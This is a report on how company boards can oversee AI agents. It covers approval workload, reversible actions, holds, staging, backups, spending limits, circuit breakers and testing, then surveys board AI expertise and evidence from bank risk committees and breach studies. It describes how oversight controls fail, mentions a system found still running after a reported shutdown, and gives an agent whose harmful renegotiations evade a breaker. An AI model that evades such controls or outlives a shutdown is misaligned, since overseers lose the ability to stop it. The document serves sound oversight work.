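Suppose an agent makes 1,000 approval requests a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 8.3 hours, a full working day without a break. If one request is bad, the reviewer has to find it among 999 good ones, after hours of correctly approving every request. A reviewer who wrongly questions 1% of the good requests will also raise about ten false alarms a day for one real error.

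Now suppose that only ten of the requests are irreversible, and the agent asks for approval of those alone.

| | All 1,000 requests | The ten irreversible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed at 30 seconds each | 8.3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Time needed at 4 minutes each | 67 hours | 40 minutes |
| Time per request if the reviewer has one hour a day | 3.6 seconds | 6 minutes |

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study took roughly four minutes and still missed many errors. Giving every request that much time would require more than eight full-time reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with two imaginary systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second uses the reviewer's attention on requests that don't need it, although most people would call it safer.

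The other 990 actions now go ahead without review, and some will be wrong. If one a day is wrong and costs $100 to undo, the company loses $100 a day, probably less than the wages for 8.3 hours of checking. The company can also inspect a random sample of these actions afterwards.

The weak point is sorting actions into reversible and irreversible, because if the software labels an irreversible action as reversible, nobody sees it in time to stop it. Asking people to sort actions by how risky they seem is not a dependable solution. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is easier to judge whether the company can get the money or data back, and management can do this in advance for each type of action.

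Even this approach can fail at scale. The company in the earlier example, whose agents take 1,000 irreversible actions a day, would again face 1,000 approval requests a day. It would have to require approval only for the largest actions, or make more of its actions reversible.

### Delays, staging and backups

Delays, staging and backups all give people time to correct an agent's mistake. They differ in when the correction takes place.

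A delay holds an action for a fixed period before it takes effect. If a company holds payments over $10,000 to new suppliers for a day, staff or a second program can compare them with purchase orders and cancel the wrong ones. As Fisher's model implies, the delay has no benefit if nobody checks the actions during it. A board should ask how many actions staff cancelled during the hold, and how many errors they found only after it ended.

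In staging, the agent works on a copy and the company tests the result before applying it to the live system. Replit separates its development and live databases on the same principle. Staging suits software and bulk changes to records. It fails when the copy differs from the live system or when staff release every change without examining it. The relevant evidence is therefore how many faulty changes the tests stopped and how many reached customers.

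Backups fail if they are too old or incomplete, or if the agent has permission to delete them. The best evidence that a backup works is a recent drill in which staff restored the whole system from it and recorded how long that took and how much data they lost. A report that the nightly backup ran successfully is much weaker evidence, because the company may never have tried to restore anything from it.

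None of these will bring back a disclosed secret, though a short hold on outgoing messages can prevent the disclosure.

### Spending limits and circuit breakers

A spending limit caps the loss without anyone having to recognise a bad payment. If an agent that pays invoices can spend at most $50,000 a day and staff reconcile the accounts every five working days, it can lose at most $250,000 between reconciliations. Volume limits do the same for actions that don't spend money, for example by capping how many records an agent may change in an hour.

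A limit on payments by AI agents has to apply to their combined total. Twenty agents with a daily limit of $50,000 each can pay out $1 million a day between them, and a limit on single payments doesn't cap the number of payments. Limits also rise over time, because staff notice each payment that a limit blocks but not the losses it prevents. The board can ask for the highest daily total, how many times limits were raised in the past year and who approved the increases. Auditors can submit a test payment just over the limit to check that it is blocked.

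A circuit breaker might halt the invoice agent if it receives more than three changes to suppliers' bank details in an hour. Stock exchanges and brokers use similar devices in automated trading. A breaker can react to a burst of errors within seconds, which no approver or committee could do.

A circuit breaker reacts only to what it measures. Sharma describes an AI purchasing agent that renegotiates contracts so successfully that an essential supplier collapses. Each contract would look like a good result, so a breaker set to count errors would never trip. A breaker that is not sensitive enough will miss problems, while one that is too sensitive will halt good work until staff turn it off. Halting an agent halfway through a job can also do harm, for instance if it has closed an old account but not yet opened the new one.

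A drill is the best evidence of how well a circuit breaker works. Staff trip the breaker on purpose and record how many actions the agent completed before it stopped, whether any other agents kept running and how long it took to restart safely. On 29 July, OpenAI discovered another version running, days after it had reported a complete shutdown. A drill might reveal this kind of gap.

### Independent testing

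Independent testers attempt forbidden actions and plant false invoices to check whether the other controls work. They did not build the agent and don't answer to those who did. Corporate Board Member argues that a written policy is useless without technical controls and tests to prove that those controls are in force.

A test result can go out of date as soon as the company changes the model or its permissions. Management may also limit the test to parts of the system they expect to pass. A useful report to the board therefore gives the test date, the version tested, what the testers could not examine, and any earlier faults that remain unfixed.

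Testers need records, and many companies may not have them. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. To expose this problem, Sharma suggests that the board pick one important decision by an agent and have management explain it as if to a court, tracing it back to the objective people had set.

### Human approval compared with built-in limits

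The case for human approval is that people know things that the designers of a rule did not foresee. For example, an accountant may remember that a supplier has just gone bankrupt. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also repeatedly saw people change their minds about what they wanted, which no limit set in advance can allow for. They conclude that human review is likely to remain important even as AI models improve. Approval also makes someone responsible for the action, although Green would reply that this can mean blaming a person who had no real chance of catching the error.

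Built-in limits apply to the thousandth request just as they do to the first, but they are rigid. A spending limit blocks an urgent, legitimate payment above the limit as well as a mistaken one, and it allows any mistaken payment below the limit.

The two approaches also slow a company down in different ways. For the invoice agent, plausible delays might be:

| Control | Effect on a routine payment | Effect on a large or unusual payment |
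|---|---|---|
| Permissions and spending limits | Under a second | None, or a wait until someone grants an exception |
| Approval of every payment | Minutes in working hours, overnight otherwise | The same |
| Approval of large payments only | None | Minutes in working hours, overnight otherwise |
| Two-person approval of large payments | None | A wait for the slower of two people |
| One-day hold on large payments | None | One day |
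| Circuit breaker | None until it trips | None until it trips |

Requiring human approval for every payment is the slowest way to handle routine work, and the evidence suggests it adds little safety. Permissions, spending limits and circuit breakers barely slow routine work, so it makes sense to install them first and keep human approval for the few remaining irreversible actions. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to want something similar. When asked what would make them give their agents more autonomy, they asked for agents with firm bounds, visible actions or reversible effects in more than half of their answers.

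Managers tend to relax even a well-chosen gate a little at a time, because they see the delay it causes every day, while the error it prevents may occur only once in several years. A board can guard against this by requiring management to report each relaxation of a control over irreversible actions, along with the test results that justified it.

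## How much AI expertise and oversight boards report

Reports on an agent's controls are useful only if some directors understand them and have time to discuss them. Researchers estimate how many boards meet this condition from company filings and surveys of directors. By mid-2026, more than a third of the largest American companies said at least one of their directors had AI experience. Most directors in a large survey that year still said their boards needed to know more about AI.

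### Directors with AI expertise

Before each annual meeting, a listed American company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the candidates for the board. Many companies include a skills matrix, a table showing each director's areas of experience. Researchers count the directors whom companies list as having AI expertise, but companies largely decide for themselves who qualifies.

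*Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting at least one director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. The share of all directors credited with such experience rose from 1% to 5%. EY's data cover annual meetings up to 29 July 2026.

According to *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026), by the business research group The Conference Board, companies disclosed AI expertise for 2.7% of S&P 500 directors as of December 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. General technology expertise was disclosed for many more directors, rising from 20% to 51% over the same period, while disclosed cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%.

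ISS STOXX's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers 3,048 American companies, including many smaller ones. In January 2026, 481 of them (16%) disclosed at least one director with specialised AI skills. Nikitas's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* reports an older study by ISS-Corporate, a separate business in the same group, which found such a director at 13% of S&P 500 companies. In 2025, EY studied 80 of the Fortune 100, the American companies with the highest revenue, and found that 44% cited AI expertise, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Skillcast's *Featured in Corporate Compliance Insights* (2025).

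| Source | Companies and date | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | S&P 500, meetings to July 2026 | AI experience cited in the proxy statement | 37% of companies, 5% of directors |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, December 2025 | Disclosed AI expertise | 2.7% of directors |
| ISS STOXX | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | Disclosed specialised AI skills | 16% of companies |
| EY's earlier study, in Skillcast | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 | AI expertise in biographies or skills matrices | 44% of companies |
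| Nikitas | S&P 500, September 2022 to September 2023 | AI-related expertise | 13% of companies |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between estimates of AI expertise on boards arises because some count companies and others count directors. A company counts as having expertise if even one of its directors does. If 5% of directors had AI expertise and were spread randomly across 11-person boards, about 43% of boards would have at least one expert (1 − 0.95¹¹).

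EY's figure of 37% of boards with at least one AI expert is somewhat lower than a random spread of experts would produce, because the experts are concentrated on fewer boards. If 5% of directors are experts, an 11-person board has 0.55 experts on average, so the 37% of boards that have any must average about 1.5 each. EY's 2022 figures are also consistent, since if 1% of directors were experts, about 10% of boards would have one, and EY reported 11%.

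The same calculation converts The Conference Board's 2.7% of directors into 26% of boards. That is still well below 37%, probably in part because The Conference Board's data ended in December 2025, before most companies had published their 2026 proxy statements.

Definitions probably explain some of the remaining difference. The Conference Board reported 1.5% for 2021, while EY reported only 1% for 2022, although the share was otherwise rising. The two evidently counted differently despite using the same data firm, ESGAUGE, which supplied EY's data and worked with The Conference Board on an earlier report about AI risk.

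If the definitions did match, the increase from 2.7% to 5% would mean about 120 more directors with AI expertise in seven months, on roughly 5,350 S&P 500 board seats. Companies may have recruited some of them, but adding a line about AI to a sitting director's biography is quicker. EY found that investors want a clearer view of how boards acquire AI skills, and that more companies are responding by highlighting their directors' relevant experience. Some of the growth since 2022 therefore probably comes from companies changing how they describe their directors.

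Company size explains most of the difference between EY's 37% and ISS STOXX's 16%. If 37% of the S&P 500 had an expert, that would be 185 companies. ISS STOXX counted 481 companies with an expert, which would leave 296 among the other 2,548 in its sample, or 12%. This estimate is rough because EY counted six months later and may have used a looser definition.

Expertise is also concentrated by industry. Five sectors, including information technology, finance and health care, contain 83% of the boards with an AI-skilled director. Within those sectors, 128 boards have two or more such directors, or 4% of all companies in the sample. If AI-skilled directors were distributed randomly across ten-person boards, only about 1% of companies would have two. But about two-thirds of the boards with expertise in the five sectors have only one AI-skilled director. ISS STOXX calls this the "lone expert"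 problem, because the board loses its expertise if that director leaves.

Old figures add to the confusion. In April 2026, Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* cited a "recent report" finding that 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI expertise. That matches the figure in Nikitas's summary, which came from filings up to September 2023. By EY's count, the share has more than tripled since 2022.

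### Disclosure and competence

Companies disclose what they want shareholders to know about a director. "AI experience" could describe someone who built machine-learning systems or someone who ran a business that bought them, and neither may ever have decided what an AI agent is allowed to do. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide from NACD, advise boards to verify directors' AI credentials. The number of expert directors also doesn't show whether they prevent failures.

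Filings can also understate what directors know. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026), written for Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, compared the 2025 filings of Meta, Citigroup and the defence company Lockheed Martin. Only Lockheed identified directors with AI expertise in a skills matrix. Meta, which develops its own AI models, published no information on directors' skills. A count based on skills matrices would therefore record no AI expert at Meta, even if some of its directors had AI expertise.

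Citigroup named no director with AI expertise but said its directors receive training on subjects including AI. Its technology committee reviews the bank's policies on generative AI. An investor who looked only for named experts would miss both the training and the committee's reviews.

### Assigned oversight and AI policies

Wenger read the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, which are very large companies within the S&P 500, and found that 54% disclosed board-level oversight of AI. Among those companies, 63% assigned oversight to a committee, usually audit or technology, and 37% kept it with the full board. About 45% disclosed an AI policy or clearly described their rules for using AI.

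Only 28% of companies disclosed both board oversight of AI and an AI policy. By subtraction, 26% disclosed oversight without a policy, 17% disclosed a policy without oversight, and 29% disclosed neither. Companies that disclosed oversight were therefore only slightly more likely to disclose a policy (about 52%) than companies overall (45%). Yet a board needs some written standard to tell management that an AI agent has exceeded its authority.

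Companies divide AI oversight in different ways. At Lockheed, the full board has the main responsibility, but the audit committee discusses AI in finance and accounting, another committee covers classified programmes, and a third oversees a sustainability plan that includes training AI developers in ethical principles. This lets directors oversee AI in subjects they already know. But an agent can work across several of these areas, and its mistakes may not clearly fall under any one committee.

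EY found that 17% of S&P 500 companies had a board committee for technology alone in 2026, up from 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2018. Most companies have instead given oversight of AI and cybersecurity to an existing committee, usually audit. Audit committees know how to test controls, but the OECD considers them already overloaded.

Disclosure of AI oversight and policies falls sharply among smaller companies. ISS STOXX found board-level oversight at only 8% of its 3,048 companies and AI policies at 9%. Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* that about 21% of companies in the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the thousand largest listed American companies, have an AI policy, up from around 15% in 2025.

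Castro and colleagues found that around seven in ten large European companies had board oversight of AI. In continental Europe, the share of large companies with an AI policy rose from about one in five to more than half in a year. A company can publish a policy much faster than it can change what its agents are technically able to do, so this rise is weak evidence that controls improved as quickly.

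Reported rates of oversight depend as much on how a study defines oversight as on which companies it covers. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024) counted a company if it had a board or board committee responsible for AI, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board. Since 13% of companies had an expert director, nearly all of the 15% would have qualified on that ground alone. ISS-Corporate's later study, *AI in Focus in 2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), notes that an AI ethics board can be a team of employees rather than part of the board of directors.

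Estimates for the Fortune 100 also differ. According to Cybersecurity Dive, EY's 2025 study, introduced in *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025), found that the share of these companies citing AI as part of board oversight rose from 16% to 48% in a year, while the share assigning AI to a committee rose from one in ten to four in ten. McKinsey found some form of AI oversight at 39% of the companies, Axios reported, even though it also counted expert directors and ethics boards. That broader definition should have produced a higher figure, so the two firms probably used filings from different periods or read them differently.

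Companies are much more willing to say that AI is a risk. The Conference Board found that 83% of the S&P 500 disclosed it as one in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. This figure, too, depends on what counts as disclosure. In August 2025, The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* put the share at 72%, while EY found AI listed as a material risk at only slightly more than a third of the Fortune 100, according to GRC Outlook's *Fortune of 100 Companies Step Up AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Larger companies usually disclose more, so the most likely explanation is that EY used a stricter test.

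### Directors' views of their own boards

Surveys can reveal what companies leave out of their filings, including directors' doubts about themselves. The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed about 600 directors of listed American companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026). PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that 71% named AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening. Only 23% said their board needed to know more about cybersecurity, according to *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, an article in the Spanish newspaper OKdiario.

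Similarly, 66% of directors in McKinsey's survey described their boards' knowledge of AI as limited. Axios reported that figure without saying how many directors answered, so it deserves less weight than PwC's.

In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, mostly from listed American companies, 23% considered their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had little or no fluency. The sample was small, and each executive decided what "fluent" meant.

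Boards that see a gap in expertise don't necessarily recruit to fill it. PwC found that 81% of directors considered fit with the board's culture very important in a new member, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise in subjects such as AI. Among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% in 2025. Only 299 people answered that question, so the 39% amounts to about a fifth of those surveyed.

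In The Conference Board's survey, 26% of executives said their company would focus on AI education for the board or on AI training, and 21% said it planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. PwC argues that directors need enough fluency to oversee AI but do not have to be experts. Sandlin and colleagues want every director to have basic knowledge of AI, so that the board does not rely on one member or committee.

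With about 600 answers, chance alone is unlikely to move a figure near 71% by more than four percentage points. Self-selection could distort it more, because directors who are enthusiastic or worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The sponsors also benefit commercially from finding that boards are unprepared, since EY, PwC and McKinsey sell advice to companies, ISS-Corporate sells them governance services, and NACD trains directors. Such a finding may still be correct, but the published figures deserve more trust than the sponsors' descriptions of them.

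### Agenda time and working controls

Discussing AI at meetings is the easiest form of oversight for a board to provide. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2025), which covers directors and others who serve the boards of listed companies, reports that more than 62% of respondents' boards set aside time for this. The survey's question on AI oversight drew 211 answers.

Far fewer had taken steps that could change what an AI system does. Sandlin and colleagues reported that about a quarter had written AI oversight into committee charters, 21% had carried out an audit to find where the company used AI, 23% had assessed how AI might disrupt the business, and 11% had approved an annual AI budget. Because the same people answered all these questions, self-selection cannot easily explain the gap between discussing AI and acting on it.

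In a global survey by the consulting firm Protiviti and its partner BoardProspects, 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) also reports that companies whose boards regularly addressed AI had reported higher returns from it. This may partly be because companies whose AI projects succeed have more to tell their boards.

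*The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, cites a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders, 11% of whom said their organisations were getting measurable results from AI at scale. Over 80% of that group reported having the governance to manage AI risk at scale, including board-level coverage. The 80% figure would be more informative beside the equivalent share for the other 89%, and both figures rest on leaders' assessments of their own organisations.

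The tools of oversight described earlier (reporting, escalation and limits on authority) leave much less trace in the surveys than discussion does.

| What a board might have | What surveys found | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda time for AI | More than 62% of boards | NACD, 211 answers, 2025 |
| AI duties in committee charters | About 25% | NACD, 211 answers, 2025 |
| An audit of where the company uses AI | 21% | NACD, 211 answers, 2025 |
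| Good metrics linking AI results and risks to business performance | At most 18% | PwC, 599 directors, 2026 |
| Escalation rules clarified in the past year | 44%, for cyber incidents only | PwC, 599 directors, 2026 |
| Approval limits for AI agents | No figure | None |

Reporting looks particularly weak. OKdiario reported that 82% of the directors in PwC's survey rated their metrics on AI results and risks fair or poor, or received none. Information about strategy was better, with 46% rating it good or excellent. A board that understands management's AI strategy but lacks good metrics has little means of seeing what goes wrong.

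The 44% figure for escalation may understate how many boards have clear rules, because it leaves out those that had them before the year began. It may also overstate how prepared boards are for AI failures, because it covers only significant cyber incidents. An agent that pays the wrong supplier using its own valid credentials may never trigger a procedure written for hacking.

### Questions about agents and irreversible actions

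No survey of directors appears to cover whether their boards have limited what AI agents may do alone, or whether those boards know which of the agents' actions are irreversible. Surveys of managers cover related questions. PwC asked 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries about cyber defence between May and July 2026. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) reports that fewer than a quarter would let AI agents contain and fix attacks without human approval. Most would confine agents to low-risk actions or keep a person in charge.

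These answers describe what leaders would permit, which may differ from what their companies' software allows. They also don't show how well the approvals work, and the earlier experiments give reason to doubt that a person will catch most errors. PwC recommends that when an outcome must always be correct, an agent's work should pass through a control that the agent cannot influence. That control could be human approval or a check by another system.

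EY (2026) surveyed senior executives responsible for AI and concluded that companies were introducing autonomous systems faster than they were developing the processes and controls for them. These executives are well placed to know about missing controls, but their answers don't show whether they told the board about them.

Even the newest work on directors tends to focus on how AI affects the business. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026), on human capital, found that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and other new technologies would affect their talent strategy. But PwC's guide for boards advises directors to expect management to define when a person must approve, review or override an AI agent's work. It is unknown how many boards have followed that advice.

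A useful survey would ask boards whether they have approved a list of actions that no agent may take on its own, and when they last saw the results of a shutdown drill. For now, the closest substitute is NACD's finding that 21% of boards had audited where their companies used AI. Such an audit is relevant because a company has to find its agents before it can tell which of their actions it could undo.

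## Whether expert directors and risk committees reduce failures

Shareholders can easily see from a company's filings whether it has an expert director or a specialised committee, but it is harder to tell whether either one prevents failures. Most of the evidence comes from banking and cybersecurity, where directors also oversee technical risks that they may not understand. Banks with powerful risk managers did better than others in the 2008 financial crisis, while banks with more financial experts on their boards did worse. Studies of risk committees have mostly found no effect.

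### Powerful risk managers at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the strength of risk management each year at 72 listed American banking groups, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets. Four of the score's six measures concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the whole bank: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average committee.

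The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis, roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth, had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

Cautious banks might choose both strong controls and safe investments, so Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was about 13% lower the next year, equivalent to a drop from 4.7% to 4.1%. This comparison removes permanent differences between banks, but a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare may cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes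 of attitude could not explain the whole result, although they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

The result is mostly about executives. Banks with more directors from the financial industry had lower scores, perhaps because banks build stronger internal controls when their boards lack expertise. The job title also became less informative over time, since only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 but all did by 2008. The officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases over the whole period. For a company that uses AI agents, the equivalent of a top-paid risk officer would be an executive senior enough to stop a profitable agent over the objections of the manager who runs it.

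### Financial experts on bank boards

Minton, Taillard and Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. In an early draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), they reported that the link between expertise and poor share returns during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

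Minton and colleagues (2012) think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. They concluded that the result did not come from powerful chief executives picking experts who would approve whatever they proposed. Another possible explanation is that banks already planning to enter complicated, risky businesses recruited directors who understood them.

*Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar pattern at 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk without performing better. These were regional banks, so the pattern is not confined to large American ones.

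Expertise helps a board pursue its aims, which may include taking more risk. An AI expert might correctly tell the board that an agent could safely do more, or might encourage it to accept a risk that falls mainly on customers and the public. The board therefore needs to decide how much irreversible harm it will tolerate, including harm to people outside the company, before it asks an expert how to use the agent.

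### Board risk committees

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger American banking groups to set up board risk committees. Legislators apparently expected the committees to reduce risk-taking. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues tested that expectation in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (2021), using banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the threshold in the original law.

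In 2006, 34 of the 95 banks above the threshold had a risk committee. These banks did not perform better or take less risk in the crisis than the other 61, and the only significant difference was that their share prices were more volatile. Stulz and colleagues then followed banks from 2003 to 2018 and compared each one before and after it added a committee. None of the study's three measures of risk changed significantly, whether the bank added the committee voluntarily or because the law required it.

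The crisis comparison covers so few banks that it could miss a modest benefit. Vulnerable banks may also have set up committees because they saw trouble coming, which would hide any good the committees did. But other researchers reached similar results by different methods. Stulz and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Balasubramanyam and others, which found no drop in share-price volatility at banks legally required to add a risk committee. They also cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that having a risk committee made no difference to banks' performance in the crisis, but that banks did better if their chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

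Stulz and colleagues theorize that a good risk committee helps a bank take the right amount of risk for its shareholders, which can mean taking more. The committee's main job is to check that the board can trust the bank's risk figures, which are often forecasts and harder to verify than accounts. Chairs of 20 risk committees told the researchers that the full board of a large institution could never give these matters the same attention in its meetings. However, other directors may leave the subject to the committee and stop discussing it.

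A board's decisions may matter more than its membership. *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, found that banks whose boards adopted risk-appetite practices, such as limits on the risks the bank may take, performed better and had lower tail risk. The banks made these changes after regulators intervened, so the regulators' other demands may explain part of the improvement.

### Silicon Valley Bank

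Silicon Valley Bank had a board risk committee when it collapsed in March 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. But it had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, concluded in an April 2023 review that management had not given the directors adequate information about the bank's risks and that the directors had not held management to account. The bank had failed its own tests of whether it could withstand heavy withdrawals, and had changed the assumptions in its risk models in ways that made its risks look smaller.

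Counting risk committees would have revealed no problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but Ellul and Yerramilli's score would have fallen when the chief risk officer's post became vacant. One failure can't show that filling the post sooner would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve was also reviewing a collapse that its own supervisors had failed to prevent, although it criticised them too. Still, the case suggests that a board overseeing AI agents could ask who has the authority to stop the agents today and whether management has recently changed how it measures their errors.

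### Technology experts and data breaches

Data breaches resemble AI failures in that a company may not notice them. Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, covers 70,606 company-years between 2004 and 2021, including 1,080 confirmed breaches. In a simple comparison, most supposed safeguards, such as technology committees and directors with technology backgrounds, were associated with more breaches. Frank attributes this to companies often adding them after an attack. When she controlled for permanent differences between companies, having a cybersecurity committee was associated with significantly fewer breaches.

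Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, also found more reported breaches at companies with a board technology committee or a chief executive with IT expertise. These companies may have had worse security, or they may have been better at finding breaches. The study covered the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 2005 to 2013.

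If an expert director persuades a company to improve both its defences and its monitoring, the company can become safer but look more dangerous because it detects a larger share of its failures.

| | Without the expert | With the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actual intrusions in ten years | 10 | 8 |
| Share the company detects | 40% | 75% |
| Breaches it can report | 4 | 6 |

The company has 20% fewer intrusions but reports 50% more breaches. Anyone studying AI incidents will face the same difficulty.

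Companies also appoint experts because they are at risk. Shi, of New York University, and others studied what happened after the European Union's data protection law raised the stakes of a breach for American companies with users in Europe. The boards of these companies added more directors with cybersecurity or IT expertise than did the boards of companies that already had to follow American health-privacy rules.

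Li, Krause and Withers (2026) report a more favourable result in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, a study of Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Among the larger companies, breaches were less likely if the chief executive had worked in IT or if the board had ties to technology companies through its directors' other board seats. The two together had a stronger effect than either alone. Such ties may bring useful advice, but they don't show that a director can examine a security report. Companies with these ties may also spend more on security for other reasons.

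Rare failures are hard to study even with perfect reporting. Breaches occurred in about 1.5% of the company-years in Frank's data. If serious AI failures were equally common, the roughly 185 S&P 500 companies that credit a director with AI experience would have about three a year between them. If those directors had halved the failure rate, they would have prevented about three more a year, a difference that random variation could easily hide. Researchers would need many years of data to detect it, and AI agents would change greatly in that time.

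### AI-savvy boards and profits

The Center for Information Systems Research at MIT has studied AI knowledge on boards, but it measured profit rather than failures. It calls a board "savvy" if at least three directors understand how new technologies will affect business, and it identifies these directors by keywords. The center reports that 26% of boards met the standard for both digital technology and AI in 2024. Their companies' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' investment) averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average. *Three Insights for the Week*, a newsletter, reports that the study covered 2,788 American companies with revenues above $1 billion, and that the other 74% averaged 3.8 points below their industries.

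The second figure adds little to the first, because if 26% of a group averages 10.9 points above the mean, the remaining 74% must average about 3.8 points below it. The gap of nearly 15 points is large, but it can't show that savvy directors caused the profits. Successful companies can attract sought-after directors more easily and have more money to spend on AI.

The definition of a savvy board has also changed. The centre's original 2019 study found that 24% of boards were digitally savvy and that their companies outperformed their peers by about 30% on several measures (Weill, Woerner and colleagues, 2025, *Digitally Savvy Boards*). *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, by Weill, Woerner and Banner, reports that 72% of boards met that definition by 2024 and that meeting it no longer distinguished better performers. The researchers infer that digital knowledge has become a basic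 requirement. Alternatively, companies quick to adopt the latest technology may tend to be unusually profitable whatever their directors contribute.

The keywords probably capture many directors whom other researchers would not count as experts. If 26% of boards had at least three savvy directors, the average across all boards would be at least 0.78 savvy directors. EY's figures for the S&P 500 in 2026 imply only about 0.55 directors with AI experience per board, even though larger companies usually have more such directors.

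Higher profits do not show that a board is preventing failures. In Minton and colleagues' study, banks with expert directors did slightly better until the financial crisis. An AI agent that acts without waiting for approval may likewise raise profits for years before it makes one very expensive mistake.

### What expert directors do differently

*Inexpert Supervision*, a study in *Management Science*, draws on interviews with 20 directors and 18 executives and consultants who advise boards on cybersecurity. Directors without expertise took the subject seriously and did much the same things as experts, such as receiving regular reports and questioning the chief information security officer. But the researchers concluded that the non-experts' oversight was mostly symbolic, because they often could not judge the answers.

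Some boards relied on the security chief to decide what they should see and what a good security programme looked like. One security chief gave the board a list of questions to ask him or her. A director with no security background met the company's technology executives every two months to examine its defences in detail, but one executive described the meetings as hours of training for the director. At another company, a director with expertise asked for an independent review. The security chief said the review would not have happened otherwise and had made the team measure its own weaknesses.

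Expert directors are also more alert to the possibility that managers leave out bad news, which most directors without expertise thought unlikely. The researchers asked 33 other security chiefs what share of their profession filters reports to the board to make themselves or their bosses look better, and the median answer was 40%. This is an impression of their peers' behaviour, not a measured rate, but it comes from people who write such reports.

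The groups also disagreed about whether boards need expertise. Five of the 15 directors without it said that effective oversight requires it, compared with four of the five expert directors and 12 of the 16 executives and consultants. Experts and non-expert directors have an equal interest in giving the answer that favors their own qualifications. The study explains how an expert could help, but it doesn't show how much harm one prevents because it did not measure whether companies with expert directors had fewer breaches.

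### The dispute over appointing an AI expert

Some commentators want boards to have a specialised AI expert, according to The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026). Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, urge caution in *Board Oversight of AI*. They argue that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to be a good director, and they think only a very small percentage of companies depend on AI enough to need such a director. Appointing an AI expert may expose a board to the complaint that it lacks an expert in some other risk, and experts from the technology industry may have investments in AI companies or ties to suppliers.

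A large company can probably overcome the shortage of candidates. *Inexpert Supervision* argues that large companies could attract cybersecurity experts if they made it a priority, and that boards can add seats. Recruiting would be harder if every company tried at once, since by EY's count about 315 S&P 500 companies still credited no director with AI experience in 2026. Expertise also goes out of date. One director in the interviews said that someone who was a cybersecurity expert five years ago might not be one today, and AI has changed at least as quickly.

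Gesser and colleagues' most serious objection is that other directors may defer to the expert, challenge management less and lose their incentive to learn about AI. Several directors in *Inexpert Supervision* had the same worry about cybersecurity experts. But a board without an expert also defers to someone, usually the manager who wrote the report. Deferring to a fellow director is safer in one respect, because that director does not run the system. Two or three directors with relevant experience would reduce the problem but take up more seats.

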